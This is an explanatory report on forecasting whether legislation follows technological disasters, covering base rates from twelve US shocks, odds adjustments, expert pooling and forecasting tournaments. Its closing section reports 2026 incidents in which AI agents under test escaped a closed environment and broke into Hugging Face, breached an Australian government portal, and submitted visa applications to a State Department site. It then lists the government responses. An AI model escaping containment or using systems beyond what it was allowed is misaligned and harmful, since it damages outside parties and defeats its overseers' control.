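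The 24-month test requires duties on an industry, and directions to a regulator do not quite meet it. Congress also passed *Public Law 96-567* (1980) in December 1980, but this set up a safety research programme and put no obvious duty on reactor owners. The regulator itself imposed many of the new requirements, including an emergency planning rule that it settled in summer 1980. Even there the two branches overlapped. According to the NRC, its general counsel briefed the commissioners before they finished the rule on what congressional staff had told him about the new Act. Meanwhile, President Carter was reorganising the agency under the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), which strengthened its chairman. A forecaster could reasonably record this case as either "statute: yes" or "agency action only".

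Whether the 737 MAX case passes depends on the starting date. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software pushed their noses down. Congress passed its law 26 months after the first crash and 22 months after the second. The hospital question starts the clock when somebody publicly confirms the technology's role. For the 737 MAX, that was arguably November 2018, when regulators warned airlines about the problem, and the case would then miss the cutoff by less than two months. Someone could also treat the crashes as two separate shocks, one of which passes, and the list would then have 13 cases.

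A forecaster who applied the hospital question literally would also drop the Colonial Pipeline case. The statute in that case required operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on themselves. The equivalent in the hospital example would be a law requiring hospitals to report AI attacks, and that law would not count.

| Coding | Count | Base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest: Three Mile Island, 737 MAX and Colonial Pipeline all fail | 4/12 | 33% | 14% to 61% |
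| Three Mile Island and 737 MAX both fail | 5/12 | 42% | 19% to 68% |
| Either one passes | 6/12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Both pass | 7/12 | 58% | 32% to 81% |

Changing the deadline has a similar effect. With a limit of 18 months, Bhopal and the 737 MAX both fail, and the count falls to 4 or 5. With a limit of 36 months, the 737 MAX passes whether the months are counted from the first crash or the second, so the count is 6 or 7. The forecaster should publish a table like this one, since a reader who sees only "50%" can't tell how many debatable decisions went into it.

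### How much twelve cases can tell us

The last column of the table uses a standard formula, the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of cases that passed and *n* is the number of cases, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 6 of 12, *p* is 0.5 and the interval runs from 25.4% to 74.6%. A true rate anywhere in that range could plausibly have produced this count. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is more conservative, runs from 21% to 79%. A forecaster would need about 92 cases to narrow the first interval to 10 points on either side of 50%.

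The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the cases were picked at random and are independent of one another, and neither is true here. This matters because the base rate differs sharply between older and newer cases. Of the five shocks before 2000, four pass and Three Mile Island may, which gives a base rate of 80% to 100%. Of the seven since 2010, only Colonial Pipeline passes and the 737 MAX may, which gives 14% to 29%.

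Congress may have become worse at passing laws, but selection bias would produce the same pattern. People have mostly forgotten old disasters that led to nothing, but they still remember recent ones regardless of what followed. The CrowdStrike outage is on the list because people remember the summer of 2024, and a similar list made in 2060 might well omit it.

Searching for old shocks that led to little government action would separate these explanations. In 1947 a ship loaded with fertiliser exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. In January 1990 a software fault crippled AT&T's long-distance telephone network for nine hours. Neither appears to have led to a federal safety statute. If a proper search confirmed that, adding both cases would lower the share from 6 of 12 (50%) to 6 of 14 (43%), and two more such cases would lower it to 6 of 16 (38%). These two were easy to think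 of, so a systematic search would probably find many more. As a starting point for the hospital attack, 50% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

The twelve cases also provide little evidence on whether having a bill ready helps, the feature that earlier seemed most promising. A relevant bill was already in Congress in six cases, and three of those ended in a law. Of the four cases with no bill, one or two did. Three Mile Island and Bhopal fall in between, because Congress had a routine bill it could attach new provisions to. With groups this small, a real effect could easily go undetected. Experts have to decide how far such features should move the estimate.

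### Treaties need a count of their own

Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are the only nuclear accidents with the highest rating on the international scale. Within months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on giving early warning of an accident and one on sending help. After Fukushima, they adopted only an action plan with no legal force. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the existing Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration that was also non-binding.

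Japan responded to the Fukushima accident with a statute that replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. A year after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American reactor operators to prepare for similar emergencies. On the ladder of responses, Fukushima counts as a "yes" for a statute in Japan, a "yes" for an agency order in the United States and a "no" for a treaty.

If we take Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the reference class, the base rate for a treaty is 1/3, with an interval from 6% to 79%, which is too wide to be useful. Among the twelve American cases, only Exxon Valdez has an obvious candidate for a resulting treaty, a 1990 convention on preparing for oil spills. One case in 12 gives a base rate of 8% and an interval of about 1% to 35%. So treaties are much rarer than statutes, even on a list that probably over-represents cases where governments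 acted.

The answer also depends on how the question is worded. The United States signed both Chernobyl conventions in 1986 but did not ratify them until 1988, more than 24 months after the accident. With a 24-month deadline, the answer is "yes" if the question is whether governments would adopt a treaty, but "no" if it is whether the United States would ratify it.

### Two centuries of corporate scandals

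A much larger dataset exists for a related subject. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) identifies 2,244 business scandals and 1,081 financial regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. The scandals include accounting fraud, bribery and investment schemes, but not general financial crises.

For each country, the researchers searched the archives of leading newspapers for a fixed list of terms, and hired local assistants who could read the language. An event counted as an accounting scandal only if it involved financial reporting, was morally or legally wrong by local standards, did material harm to outsiders and caused a public outcry. At least two people classified each event independently, and local experts checked the lists. The journal had accepted the research plan before the results were known, so the researchers could not choose their main tests to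 suit them.

The rule still allowed some selection bias. The team started from scandals described in earlier books and articles, and it counted later discussion by scholars as part of the evidence for an outcry. Scholars are more likely to write about a scandal that changed the law. The newspaper search will have reduced this bias but not removed it.

To find out which came first, Hail and colleagues used a Granger test, which checks whether one series of events helps to predict another. In simplified form, their model is

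chance of a new regulation this year = *a* + *b* × (recent scandals) + *c* × (recent regulations) + controls

"Recent" means the average over the previous three years, and the controls include national income, inflation and fixed differences between countries. The actual model is a logit, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. If *b* is positive, scandals help to predict regulation even after allowing for a country's past regulation. A second equation swaps the roles of scandals and regulation. Because the test is about prediction, a positive result doesn't prove that scandals cause regulation.

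The table gives the estimated change when a country goes from no such events in the past three years to at least one in each of those years.

| Events in each of the past three years | Chance of a new regulation | Chance of a new scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals | +6 points | +31 points |
| Regulations | +13 points | +12 points |

In an average year, a country had a 21% chance of at least one new regulation and a 29% chance of at least one new scandal. Scandals came before regulations, but three years of scandals in a row raised the chance of new regulation by only about 6 percentage points. Recent regulation predicted new regulation better than recent scandals did. For the hospital attack, this suggests checking whether Congress has recently been passing technology laws of any kind, as well as how shocking the attack is.

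New regulations also tended to come before new scandals. Firms may have moved their misconduct to areas the rules did not cover, or governments may have failed to enforce the rules. New rules can also make existing behaviour scandalous. Until 1977, American companies could treat bribing foreign officials as a cost of doing business. A law passed that year made it a crime, and prosecutions followed. Hail and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A forecaster who sees a scandal and a law close together should check which came first. The British Parliament, for example, passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, a few months before the South Sea Bubble burst.

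The link from scandals to regulation appears in emerging markets but not in developed ones, and across all the years after 1945 but not in those since 1970. It is therefore weakest for recent decades in developed countries, the cases an American forecaster most needs. With the strictest controls, the link is significant only at the 10% level. For accounting scandals and accounting rules alone, it appears only in the simplest model. When countries are examined individually, 14 of the 26 show the link.

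The researchers suggest that scandals and rules have been too common since 1970 for the test to work. Britain had only six years without a scandal and Japan had eight, which leaves few scandal-free years for comparison. The test may also miss fast responses because it looks for regulation only in the years after a scandal. WorldCom collapsed in June 2002 and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July, so the pair added nothing to the measured effect.

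These figures also show a weakness in the 24-month test, because countries often adopt a new financial regulation within two years even without a scandal. If a country has a 21% chance of a new regulation each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in any two years is 1 − 0.79², or about 38%. Since 1970 the 26 countries have together adopted an average of 14.7 regulations a year, a little over one per country every two years. If those arrived at random, about 68% of two-year periods in a given country would contain at least one.

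The same could be true of some of the twelve shocks. Congress regularly renews aviation laws, and it had passed a large aviation act, with many safety provisions, 24 days before the first 737 MAX crash. If the crash had happened two years earlier, that act would have counted as a response to it under a loose test. A careful forecaster would therefore run the count twice, once on the 24 months after each shock and once on ordinary 24-month periods for the same industries. The difference between the two rates is a better guide to the effect of shocks than either rate alone.

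The American counts in the dataset can't be used directly as a base rate. INET's *How Well Does Financial Regulation Work?*, a summary for the institute that helped to fund the study, gives 230 scandals and 48 regulatory initiatives in the United States since the 1850s. Dividing 48 by 230 gives 21%, but this is the share of scandals followed by a rule only if each rule responded to a single, different scandal. In 2002 there were 26 scandals and four regulatory events. Someone who scored each scandal separately could credit the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to all 26 and report a success rate of 100% for that year, although Congress passed the Act only once. It would be safer to treat such a cluster as one shock, or to check for a new rule in the 24 months after each of the 230 scandals and report how many different laws account for the successes.

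## How experts adjust the count for differences between cases

The twelve American shocks gave a base rate of about 50% for a federal safety statute within 24 months. None of them involved an AI agent, and five happened before 2000, when Congress seems to have passed such laws more readily. Experts have to decide how much differences like these should change the base rate. They can choose among three formulas, which sometimes give opposite forecasts for the same cases.

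### The closest case and the weighted average

Green and Armstrong's rule forecasts the outcome of the most similar case. In the earlier example, the most similar case was a virus (similarity 7), so the forecast was no statute, although the other two cases (5 and 3) both ended in statutes. The rule makes sense if experts can reliably identify the closest case and the other cases add no further information. It produces an outcome rather than a probability.

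The similarity-weighted average uses every case, in proportion to its rating:

forecast = sum of (rating × outcome) ÷ sum of ratings

The outcome is 1 for a statute and 0 for no statute. The weighted average for the expert's three cases is (7 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 1) ÷ (7 + 5 + 3) = 8/15, or 53%. A plain count of the same cases would give 2/3, or 67%.

Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, recommend this kind of average to executives who can't say what causes success in their situation. Like Green and Armstrong, they warn against favourite analogies, but averaging helps with that only if the list includes cases that contradict the favourites. An expert who recalls only shocks that led to laws will get a 100% chance of a law, whatever the ratings are.

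The average also weights cases in proportion to their ratings, so a case rated 10 counts twice as much as one rated 5, which may not be what the raters meant. If the forecaster squares the ratings to give close matches more weight, the 53% becomes 34/83, or 41%, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either version.

The result may not be a probability. In 1995, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a formal theory of reasoning from remembered cases. As *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) explains, their theory has no concept of probability, and the decision maker knows only how earlier decisions turned out. Anyone who reads 53% as a chance of 53 in 100 adds an assumption that they could check only by scoring many such forecasts.

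Uneven weights also reduce the effective size of a small sample. Suppose an expert rates the CrowdStrike outage 9, the Colonial Pipeline attack 5 and the other ten American cases 2 each. If Colonial Pipeline and five of the cases rated 2 count as passes, the weighted average is 15/34, or 44%. The usual formula for the effective number of cases is (sum of ratings)² ÷ (sum of squared ratings), which gives about 8 here, compared with 12 if all the ratings were equal.

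### Multiplying the odds

The remaining method keeps the base rate and asks experts only about the differences. It works with odds, the probability of a law divided by the probability of no law. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 20% is odds of 0.25. Experts give each relevant difference a factor, above 1 if it makes a law more likely and below 1 if it makes a law less likely:

adjusted odds = base odds × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

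adjusted probability = adjusted odds ÷ (1 + adjusted odds)

Odds are more convenient here than probabilities because odds have no upper limit. Doubling a 60% probability would give an impossible 120%, but doubling the equivalent odds from 1.5 to 3 gives a probability of 75%.

For the hospital attack, an expert might name three differences from the twelve cases. The factors are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

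| Step | Factor | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 6 of 12 | – | 1.00 | 50% |
| Congress has passed fewer such laws since 2010 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Several AI safety bills exist and have active sponsors | 1.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Congress may put the new duties on hospitals, which would not count | 0.6 | 0.45 | 31% |

This calculation is right only if each difference has the same effect whether or not the others are present. It also carries over any error in the base rate.

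Because the factors are guesses, a cautious forecaster might apply only half of the adjustment. The natural way to do this is on the log-odds scale, by halving the sum of the factors' logarithms, which is the same as taking the square root of the combined factor. The square root of 0.45 is 0.67, which gives a probability of 40%. The choice of half is also a judgment, and a forecaster with a long record could instead use the fraction that would have scored best in the past.

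The twelve cases give several base rates, depending on how the forecaster codes the arguable ones, so the forecaster has to recompute the adjustment for each rate.

| Historical count | Base rate | Full adjustment | Half adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 18% | 25% |
| 5 of 12 | 42% | 24% | 32% |
| 6 of 12 | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 7 of 12 | 58% | 39% | 48% |

Two debatable coding decisions about Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX raise the fully adjusted forecast from 24% to 39%, which is about as much as most of the individual factors shift it.

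### What a factor should measure

A factor should compare the target with the average case in the reference class. When there are enough cases, the forecaster can calculate it:

factor = share of the cases with a law that have the feature ÷ share of the cases without a law that have it

In the 20 imaginary shocks, a bill already existed in 4 of the 5 cases that led to laws and in 5 of the 15 that did not. The factor for an existing bill is therefore 0.80 ÷ 0.33, or 2.4. Multiplying the base odds of 5/15 by 2.4 gives odds of 0.8, which is a probability of 44%. This matches the direct count of 4 laws in the 9 shocks with a bill.

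It is better to ask an expert "How much more likely is a law here than after a typical shock on this list?" than "How much does a bill help?" The odds of a law were 4 to 5 with a bill and 1 to 10 without one, which is eight times as high, so an expert who hears the second question may well answer about 8. Multiplying the base odds by 8 gives a 73% chance of a law, which is far too high because the base rate already includes the nine shocks that had bills.

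The real cases give a rough check on the illustrative factors. If the 737 MAX counts as the sixth shock that led to a law, then 2 of the 6 shocks that led to laws have happened since 2010, compared with 5 of the 6 that did not, and the factor for recent shocks is 0.4. If Three Mile Island counts as the sixth instead, the factor is 0.17. An expert's factor of 0.5 is a smaller adjustment than either, which is reasonable with only seven recent cases.

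In the twelve cases, having an existing bill appears to make no difference, because half of the shocks with laws and half of those without had a relevant bill. But one of those bills would mainly have made it easier to test self-driving cars, and another was a broad bill on oil leasing. Leaving out both bills raises the factor from 1 to 3. The chosen factor of 1.5 is between these values and is based mostly on case studies such as Exxon Valdez. The factor of 0.6 for duties that fall on hospitals is pure judgment, although Congress did something similar after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

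*The outside view* gives an example with better data, about Big Brown, a horse that needed to win a third race to complete the Triple Crown of American racing. Nearly 90% of horses in that position succeeded up to 1950, but only 3 of 20 did afterwards, possibly because breeding had improved and more horses were running. The chapter therefore starts from the later rate of 15%, then compares Big Brown's speed with that of earlier contenders, using a standard rating that allows for the state of the track. Someone forecasting a law also has a record that changed over time, but has no similar standard rating for comparing bills.

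### Errors in the adjustment

Multiplying factors counts some evidence twice when the differences are related. In the imaginary data, attacks on computer systems made up 1 of the 5 cases with laws and 11 of the 15 without, which gives a factor of 0.27. A forecaster who multiplied the base odds by this and by the 2.4 for an existing bill would get a probability of 18%. That is too low, because few of the computer attacks came when a bill was ready, so the two factors overlap. The forecaster would do better to use only the factor for the bill, which gives 44%.

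Experts can also look only for differences that push the estimate in one direction. Someone who expects Congress to do nothing may list the factors of 0.5 and 0.6, forget about the bills, and arrive at 23%, while someone who expects a law may list only the bills and arrive at 60%. This can happen even if every factor they used is accurate. The administrator can reduce the problem by asking each expert for the strongest difference in each direction before anyone multiplies the factors.

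Finally, a forecaster may count the same feature twice, first when choosing the cases and again when adjusting the base rate. Suppose the forecaster considers old cases irrelevant and counts only the seven since 2010. If the 737 MAX passes, the base rate is 2/7, or 29%. An expert who then applies the factor of 0.5 for recent Congresses will lower it to 17%, even though all seven cases already come from recent Congresses. This mistake is most likely when one person builds the reference class and another adjusts the rate, so experts should see the entry rule and the list of cases as well as the percentage.

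### What adjustments did to sales forecasts

The structured analogies experiments gave mixed results on experts who overrode their own analogies. Much more evidence comes from companies that forecast sales, where software produces a first forecast and managers then adjust it.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products from three manufacturers and a retailer. Each record included the software's forecast, the managers' final forecast and the actual sales. Staff from marketing, sales, production and other departments typically met to review the software's forecasts, and changed them if they knew of something like a promotion. They changed 19% of the forecasts overall, but the share ranged from 8% for one of the retailer's product groups to 92% at the food manufacturer.

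*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that experts' changes to the software's sales forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers attribute to optimism. Upward changes were also bigger. At the manufacturers, they averaged 57.5% of the software's forecast, compared with 21.7% for downward changes, although part of that gap exists because a sales forecast can't be cut by more than 100%.

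The small changes were probably harmful because people made them when they had nothing to add. Fildes and colleagues review laboratory studies in which forecasters saw patterns in random fluctuations and corrected for them. In one study, people continued even while a display showed that the changes were making their forecasts worse and costing them money. Adjustments usually helped when they reflected reliable information about an event the statistical model had left out.

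For the hospital attack, this suggests ignoring small factors, perhaps those between 0.8 and 1.25 (a guessed cut-off), which would each move a 50% forecast by less than 6 points. It also suggests asking for a specific fact behind each factor, such as a named bill or a scheduled vote, rather than a general feeling that this time is different.

Sales forecasting is very different from forecasting regulation, though. A sales manager sees the result within a week or a month and can learn from it, whereas a person who adjusts a forecast about Congress may wait two years for a single outcome. The software's forecasts also draw on a regular sales history, and twelve disasters are not a comparable series. The bias may also run in a different direction. Sales staff have reasons to hope for high sales, but experts on AI policy include people who want a law and people who are paid to prevent one. Fildes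 and colleagues cite an earlier study of a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought organisational politics had influenced their forecasts.

### Similarity ratings and film revenue

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports the best-known test of the weighted average. The weighted average predicted the revenue of Hollywood films better than regression models, the standard statistical method for the task.

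Courtney and colleagues, two of whom worked on the film study, report that ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each of 19 new films, including its plot and stars, and rated how similar the film was to earlier releases. The researchers then forecast each new film's revenue by averaging the earlier films' revenues, weighted by those ratings. On average, the forecasts were "twice as accurate" as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

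Other accounts give different figures. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo says that adding the similarity ratings to a regression, using 40 earlier films for comparison, gave an average error of 25%. A studio head had told him that the studio's own error was about 100% and that it used one or at most two earlier films as a guide. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* says that the right reference class can cut errors by 70%. So it's unclear whether the ratings replaced the regression or supplemented it, and how much they helped. With 19 films, a few surprise hits could change the answer considerably.

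In their other test, Lovallo and colleagues studied private equity, the business of buying stakes in companies to sell later at a profit, and found that a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. McKinsey's article describes an exercise at a private equity firm whose staff expected a median return of about 50% on an investment. When they listed the most similar investments, their forecast turned out to be more than double the returns on those investments. Without the investment's eventual return, we can't tell whether the forecast or the comparison was closer.

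These findings seem to contradict Green and Armstrong's experiment, in which the closest case alone beat weighted analogies. This is probably because their experts recalled only about two cases each, whereas the film study had dozens of earlier films to draw on, chosen by genre, actors and story. If so, forecasters should use the closest case alone when experts are working from memory, and consider weighting when somebody has searched for cases systematically.

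Film revenue is also easier to forecast than legislation. Every film has a revenue figure, there are hundreds of films to choose from, and audiences decide which ones succeed by the same features that the raters judged. Members of Congress don't vote on how closely a new shock resembles an old one. Using raters who have no stake in the result, as the filmgoers did not, would transfer well, though. A forecaster could ask people who don't know what Congress did to rate short, disguised descriptions of past shocks, so that knowing the outcome couldn't bias their ratings toward the cases that led to laws.

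### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

The evidence closest to the hospital question comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, has run since about 2010. Thousands of volunteers and paid participants gave probabilities for events such as missile tests, elections and cabinet appointments.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, report a four-year experiment by the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the first series of tournaments. The project randomly assigned forecasters to either no training or a course of less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to find a comparison class and start from its base rate. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those of untrained forecasters in the first to fourth years, respectively. Because the assignment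 was random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between people who chose their own method.

But the course covered several techniques, so the gain can't be credited to base rates alone. In the first year, another group took a different course that taught them to challenge their assumptions and think through best and worst cases, and they improved by 11%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which techniques they had used. Those who ticked comparison classes did better than those who ticked nothing, but they had chosen when to use the technique and may have been better forecasters anyway.

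Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained software to recognise when forecasters' written explanations referred to past frequencies. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, for example, one forecaster speculated about its leader's need for attention, while another used a comparison class, noting that the last comparable launch had been in 2017.

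The software scored 27,507 explanations by 485 people in a 2019 tournament for their use of comparison classes. The correlation between a person's average score and their accuracy was 0.18. In a larger set of 69,263 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, it was 0.32. Differences in the use of comparison classes are therefore associated with about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the first set and about 10% in the second. Longer explanations also tended to score higher, so some of this may reflect effort, but accuracy was more strongly linked to the use of comparison classes than to length.

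People were poor judges of whether they had used the method. Their own reports correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, less than half the correlation for the software's scores in the same year. An administrator should therefore ask an expert for the cases and the count, rather than accept the assurance that "I took the base rate into account".

The study also gives some support for asking experts for reasons on both sides. Accurate forecasters were more likely to weigh conflicting considerations, with a correlation of 0.20 in the 2019 tournament and 0.28 in the larger set. Giving many arguments for one conclusion was a weaker sign of accuracy.

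About 70% of the 2019 questions concerned politics or international relations, so these tournaments are much closer to government behaviour than sales or films are. But the average 2019 question was open for 97 days, while the hospital question covers two years. Many tournament questions also had an obvious comparison class, such as earlier missile launches, and forecasters could revise their numbers as news came in. These studies don't measure how well people adjust a base rate drawn from a dozen dissimilar disasters.

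### Which experts to ask

The three factors in the worked example require different knowledge. An AI engineer may be able to judge whether the agent could do the same thing again next month, whether the developer has a fix, and whether investigators are likely to blame the hospitals' old software. But the engineer may not know whether a Senate committee has time for a bill. A former committee aide would know that, and whether sponsors could attach the text to the annual defence bill. Neither necessarily knows what usually happens after a disaster.

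The person who knows the past cases checks whether a supposed difference is real. For example, the engineer might propose a factor of 0.5 because AI companies will lobby hard against a law. But oil companies, drug makers and railways lobbied too, and the base rate already reflects their efforts. The factor should be below 1 only if AI companies are likely to lobby more effectively than those industries did, which someone who has studied only AI can't judge.

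Political knowledge may improve forecasts less than people expect. In the fourth year of Chang and colleagues' experiment, forecasters who said they had relied on knowledge of powerful individuals or institutional rules were no more accurate as a result. They were mostly well-educated amateurs answering questions about many countries, so the finding may not apply to a committee aide, who knows far more about one legislature. Even so, it is a reason to ask the aide for checkable facts, such as which senators have agreed to co-sponsor a bill, rather than an impression of the mood in Congress.

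Each expert could supply only the factors they understand, and an administrator could multiply them. This prevents an engineer from guessing about the Senate, but leaves nobody responsible for noticing overlapping factors. It seems better to circulate all the proposed factors with their reasons, ask the historian and the aide to strike out duplicates, and then have each expert give a complete forecast privately.

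### Combining several forecasts

Suppose three experts finish with 31%, 45% and 60%. The administrator can combine them by taking the geometric mean of their odds:

pooled odds = (odds 1 × odds 2 × odds 3)^(1/3)

The odds are 0.45, 0.82 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.55, its cube root is 0.82, and the pooled probability is 45%.

This method works well with factors. If all three experts started from the same base rate, the pooled odds are that base rate's odds multiplied by the geometric mean of the experts' combined factors, which here is 0.82. If someone later recodes a case and the base rate falls from 50% to 42%, the administrator can apply the same 0.82 to the new odds and get 37% without going back to the experts.

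The ordinary average and the median also give 45% in this example, but the methods can give very different results when one expert is extreme. If the lowest forecast were 2% instead of 31%, the ordinary average would be 36% and the median would still be 45%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give 23%. With the geometric mean, a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. That is appropriate if the expert knows something decisive, such as a leader's firm promise to block every AI bill, but a serious mistake if the expert is just overconfident. The administrator should ask for the expert's reason before pooling, and could use the median if there isn't a good one.

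Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting tournaments* that the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts partly by refining how it combined forecasts, and also through training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together. In a class on the project's methods published by Edge (2015), the organisers describe algorithms that draw on forecasters' track records. Some also push the pooled forecast away from 50%, because people who each hold different evidence tend to be too cautious.

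Little of this is available for the hospital attack. No expert has a track record on laws that follow AI disasters, so the administrator has no basis for weighting one above another. Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50% would also be hard to justify, because these experts all started from the same twelve cases and share much of their evidence. Equal weights are the sensible default until somebody has scored enough forecasts to improve on them.

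The spread of the forecasts is also useful. If the 31% and 60% forecasts differ because one expert thinks Congress will regulate hospitals and the other thinks it will regulate AI companies, the client can watch for the first draft bills and update the forecast. A report that gives only the pooled 45% leaves out this disagreement.

### Language models as assistants

Language models can help with the adjustment by suggesting past cases, proposing a base rate or rating similarities. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 ways of instructing models to forecast. Most made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, but telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of updating odds much like the factors above, tended to make their forecasts worse. The study used models from 2024, and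 newer ones are far more capable, so the size of these effects may have changed.

Testing a model on old disasters is difficult because its training data usually includes what happened next. If someone asks how likely Congress was to act after the Exxon Valdez spill, the model may answer well only because its training data covered the Oil Pollution Act. Disguising the case may not help if the details still identify it. Researchers therefore prefer questions that resolved after the model's training ended, but some collections of these questions drawn from prediction markets include items such as "Daily coinflip", which nobody can forecast with skill.

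A model's knowledge of outcomes can also distort its similarity ratings, so it shouldn't replace raters who don't know what Congress did. A forecaster shouldn't ask it for "disasters like this one" and count the results either, because the list will probably over-represent shocks that led to famous laws, as lists from experts' memories do. The model may also invent cases, so somebody has to check each one against a newspaper archive.

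A model is more useful as a second searcher. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A forecaster can do the same with two independent searches for past shocks:

estimated total = (cases in search A × cases in search B) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose experts list 16 shocks that led to laws and a model's search finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 16 × 15 ÷ 12 = 20. For shocks that led to nothing, the experts list 16 and the model finds 20, but only 4 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 16 × 20 ÷ 4 = 80. The estimated base rate of laws is then 20 out of 100, or 20%, compared with 16 out of 32, or 50%, from the experts' list alone.

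This method estimates the difference in recall rates that makes famous disasters misleading. It assumes the two searches are independent, which they won't be if both are more likely to find the best-known cases. The lists will then overlap too much, and the estimated totals will be too low. The forecaster can reduce the overlap by having the model search newspaper archives year by year instead of relying on its training data.

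## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI systems under test repeatedly broke into or misused computers outside the companies that were testing them. Governments' responses provide a first, informal test of forecasting from past cases. A full test must wait until July 2028, when the 24-month deadline that starts with OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure ends.

### The incidents

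In July, AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. In a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI writes that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their full hacking ability.

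Another OpenAI breach affected the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*. The article, written by an executive at a security company, counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and puts the likely total at more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

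### The record up to early December

The table places American federal acts on the ladder of responses.

| Date in 2026 | Official act | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | None yet, because a bill counts only if it becomes law |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Formal inquiry |
| Late September | The United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | None, because a treaty needs binding duties |
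| 29 September | The heads of six technology companies sign an accord with President Trump | Voluntary agreement |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms that it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal inquiry |
| 4 October | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI | Formal inquiry |
| 9 October | The task force tells AI companies to disclose incidents immediately | Disputed |
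| 14 October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal inquiry |
| 16 October | Three agencies publish advice on incidents during AI testing | None, because companies may ignore it |
| 19 November | House members launch an AI safety caucus | Statement |

Congress had passed no AI safety statute by 4 December. Several bills and drafts were circulating, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

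The accord of 29 September is the highest rung that officials clearly reached. Its main measures are internal and outside audits of AI safety, which companies are not legally required to carry out. News of the FTC's investigation came one day later (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

The FTC's demands of 14 October have more force than the accord. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each one runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before possible litigation. They still belong on the inquiry rung because they require recipients to hand over documents, not to make AI safer.

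The entry for 9 October is the hardest to classify. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The task force responded by telling all AI companies to disclose such incidents and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relayed an Axios report that the task force considered this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But the task force's statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

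Later events suggest that the demand was not a binding order. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, appeared on television two days later, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the task force as still considering mandatory reporting. A careful researcher would therefore record "no binding order", but one who relied on headlines would probably record a binding order because Aydogan's headline uses the word "mandates".

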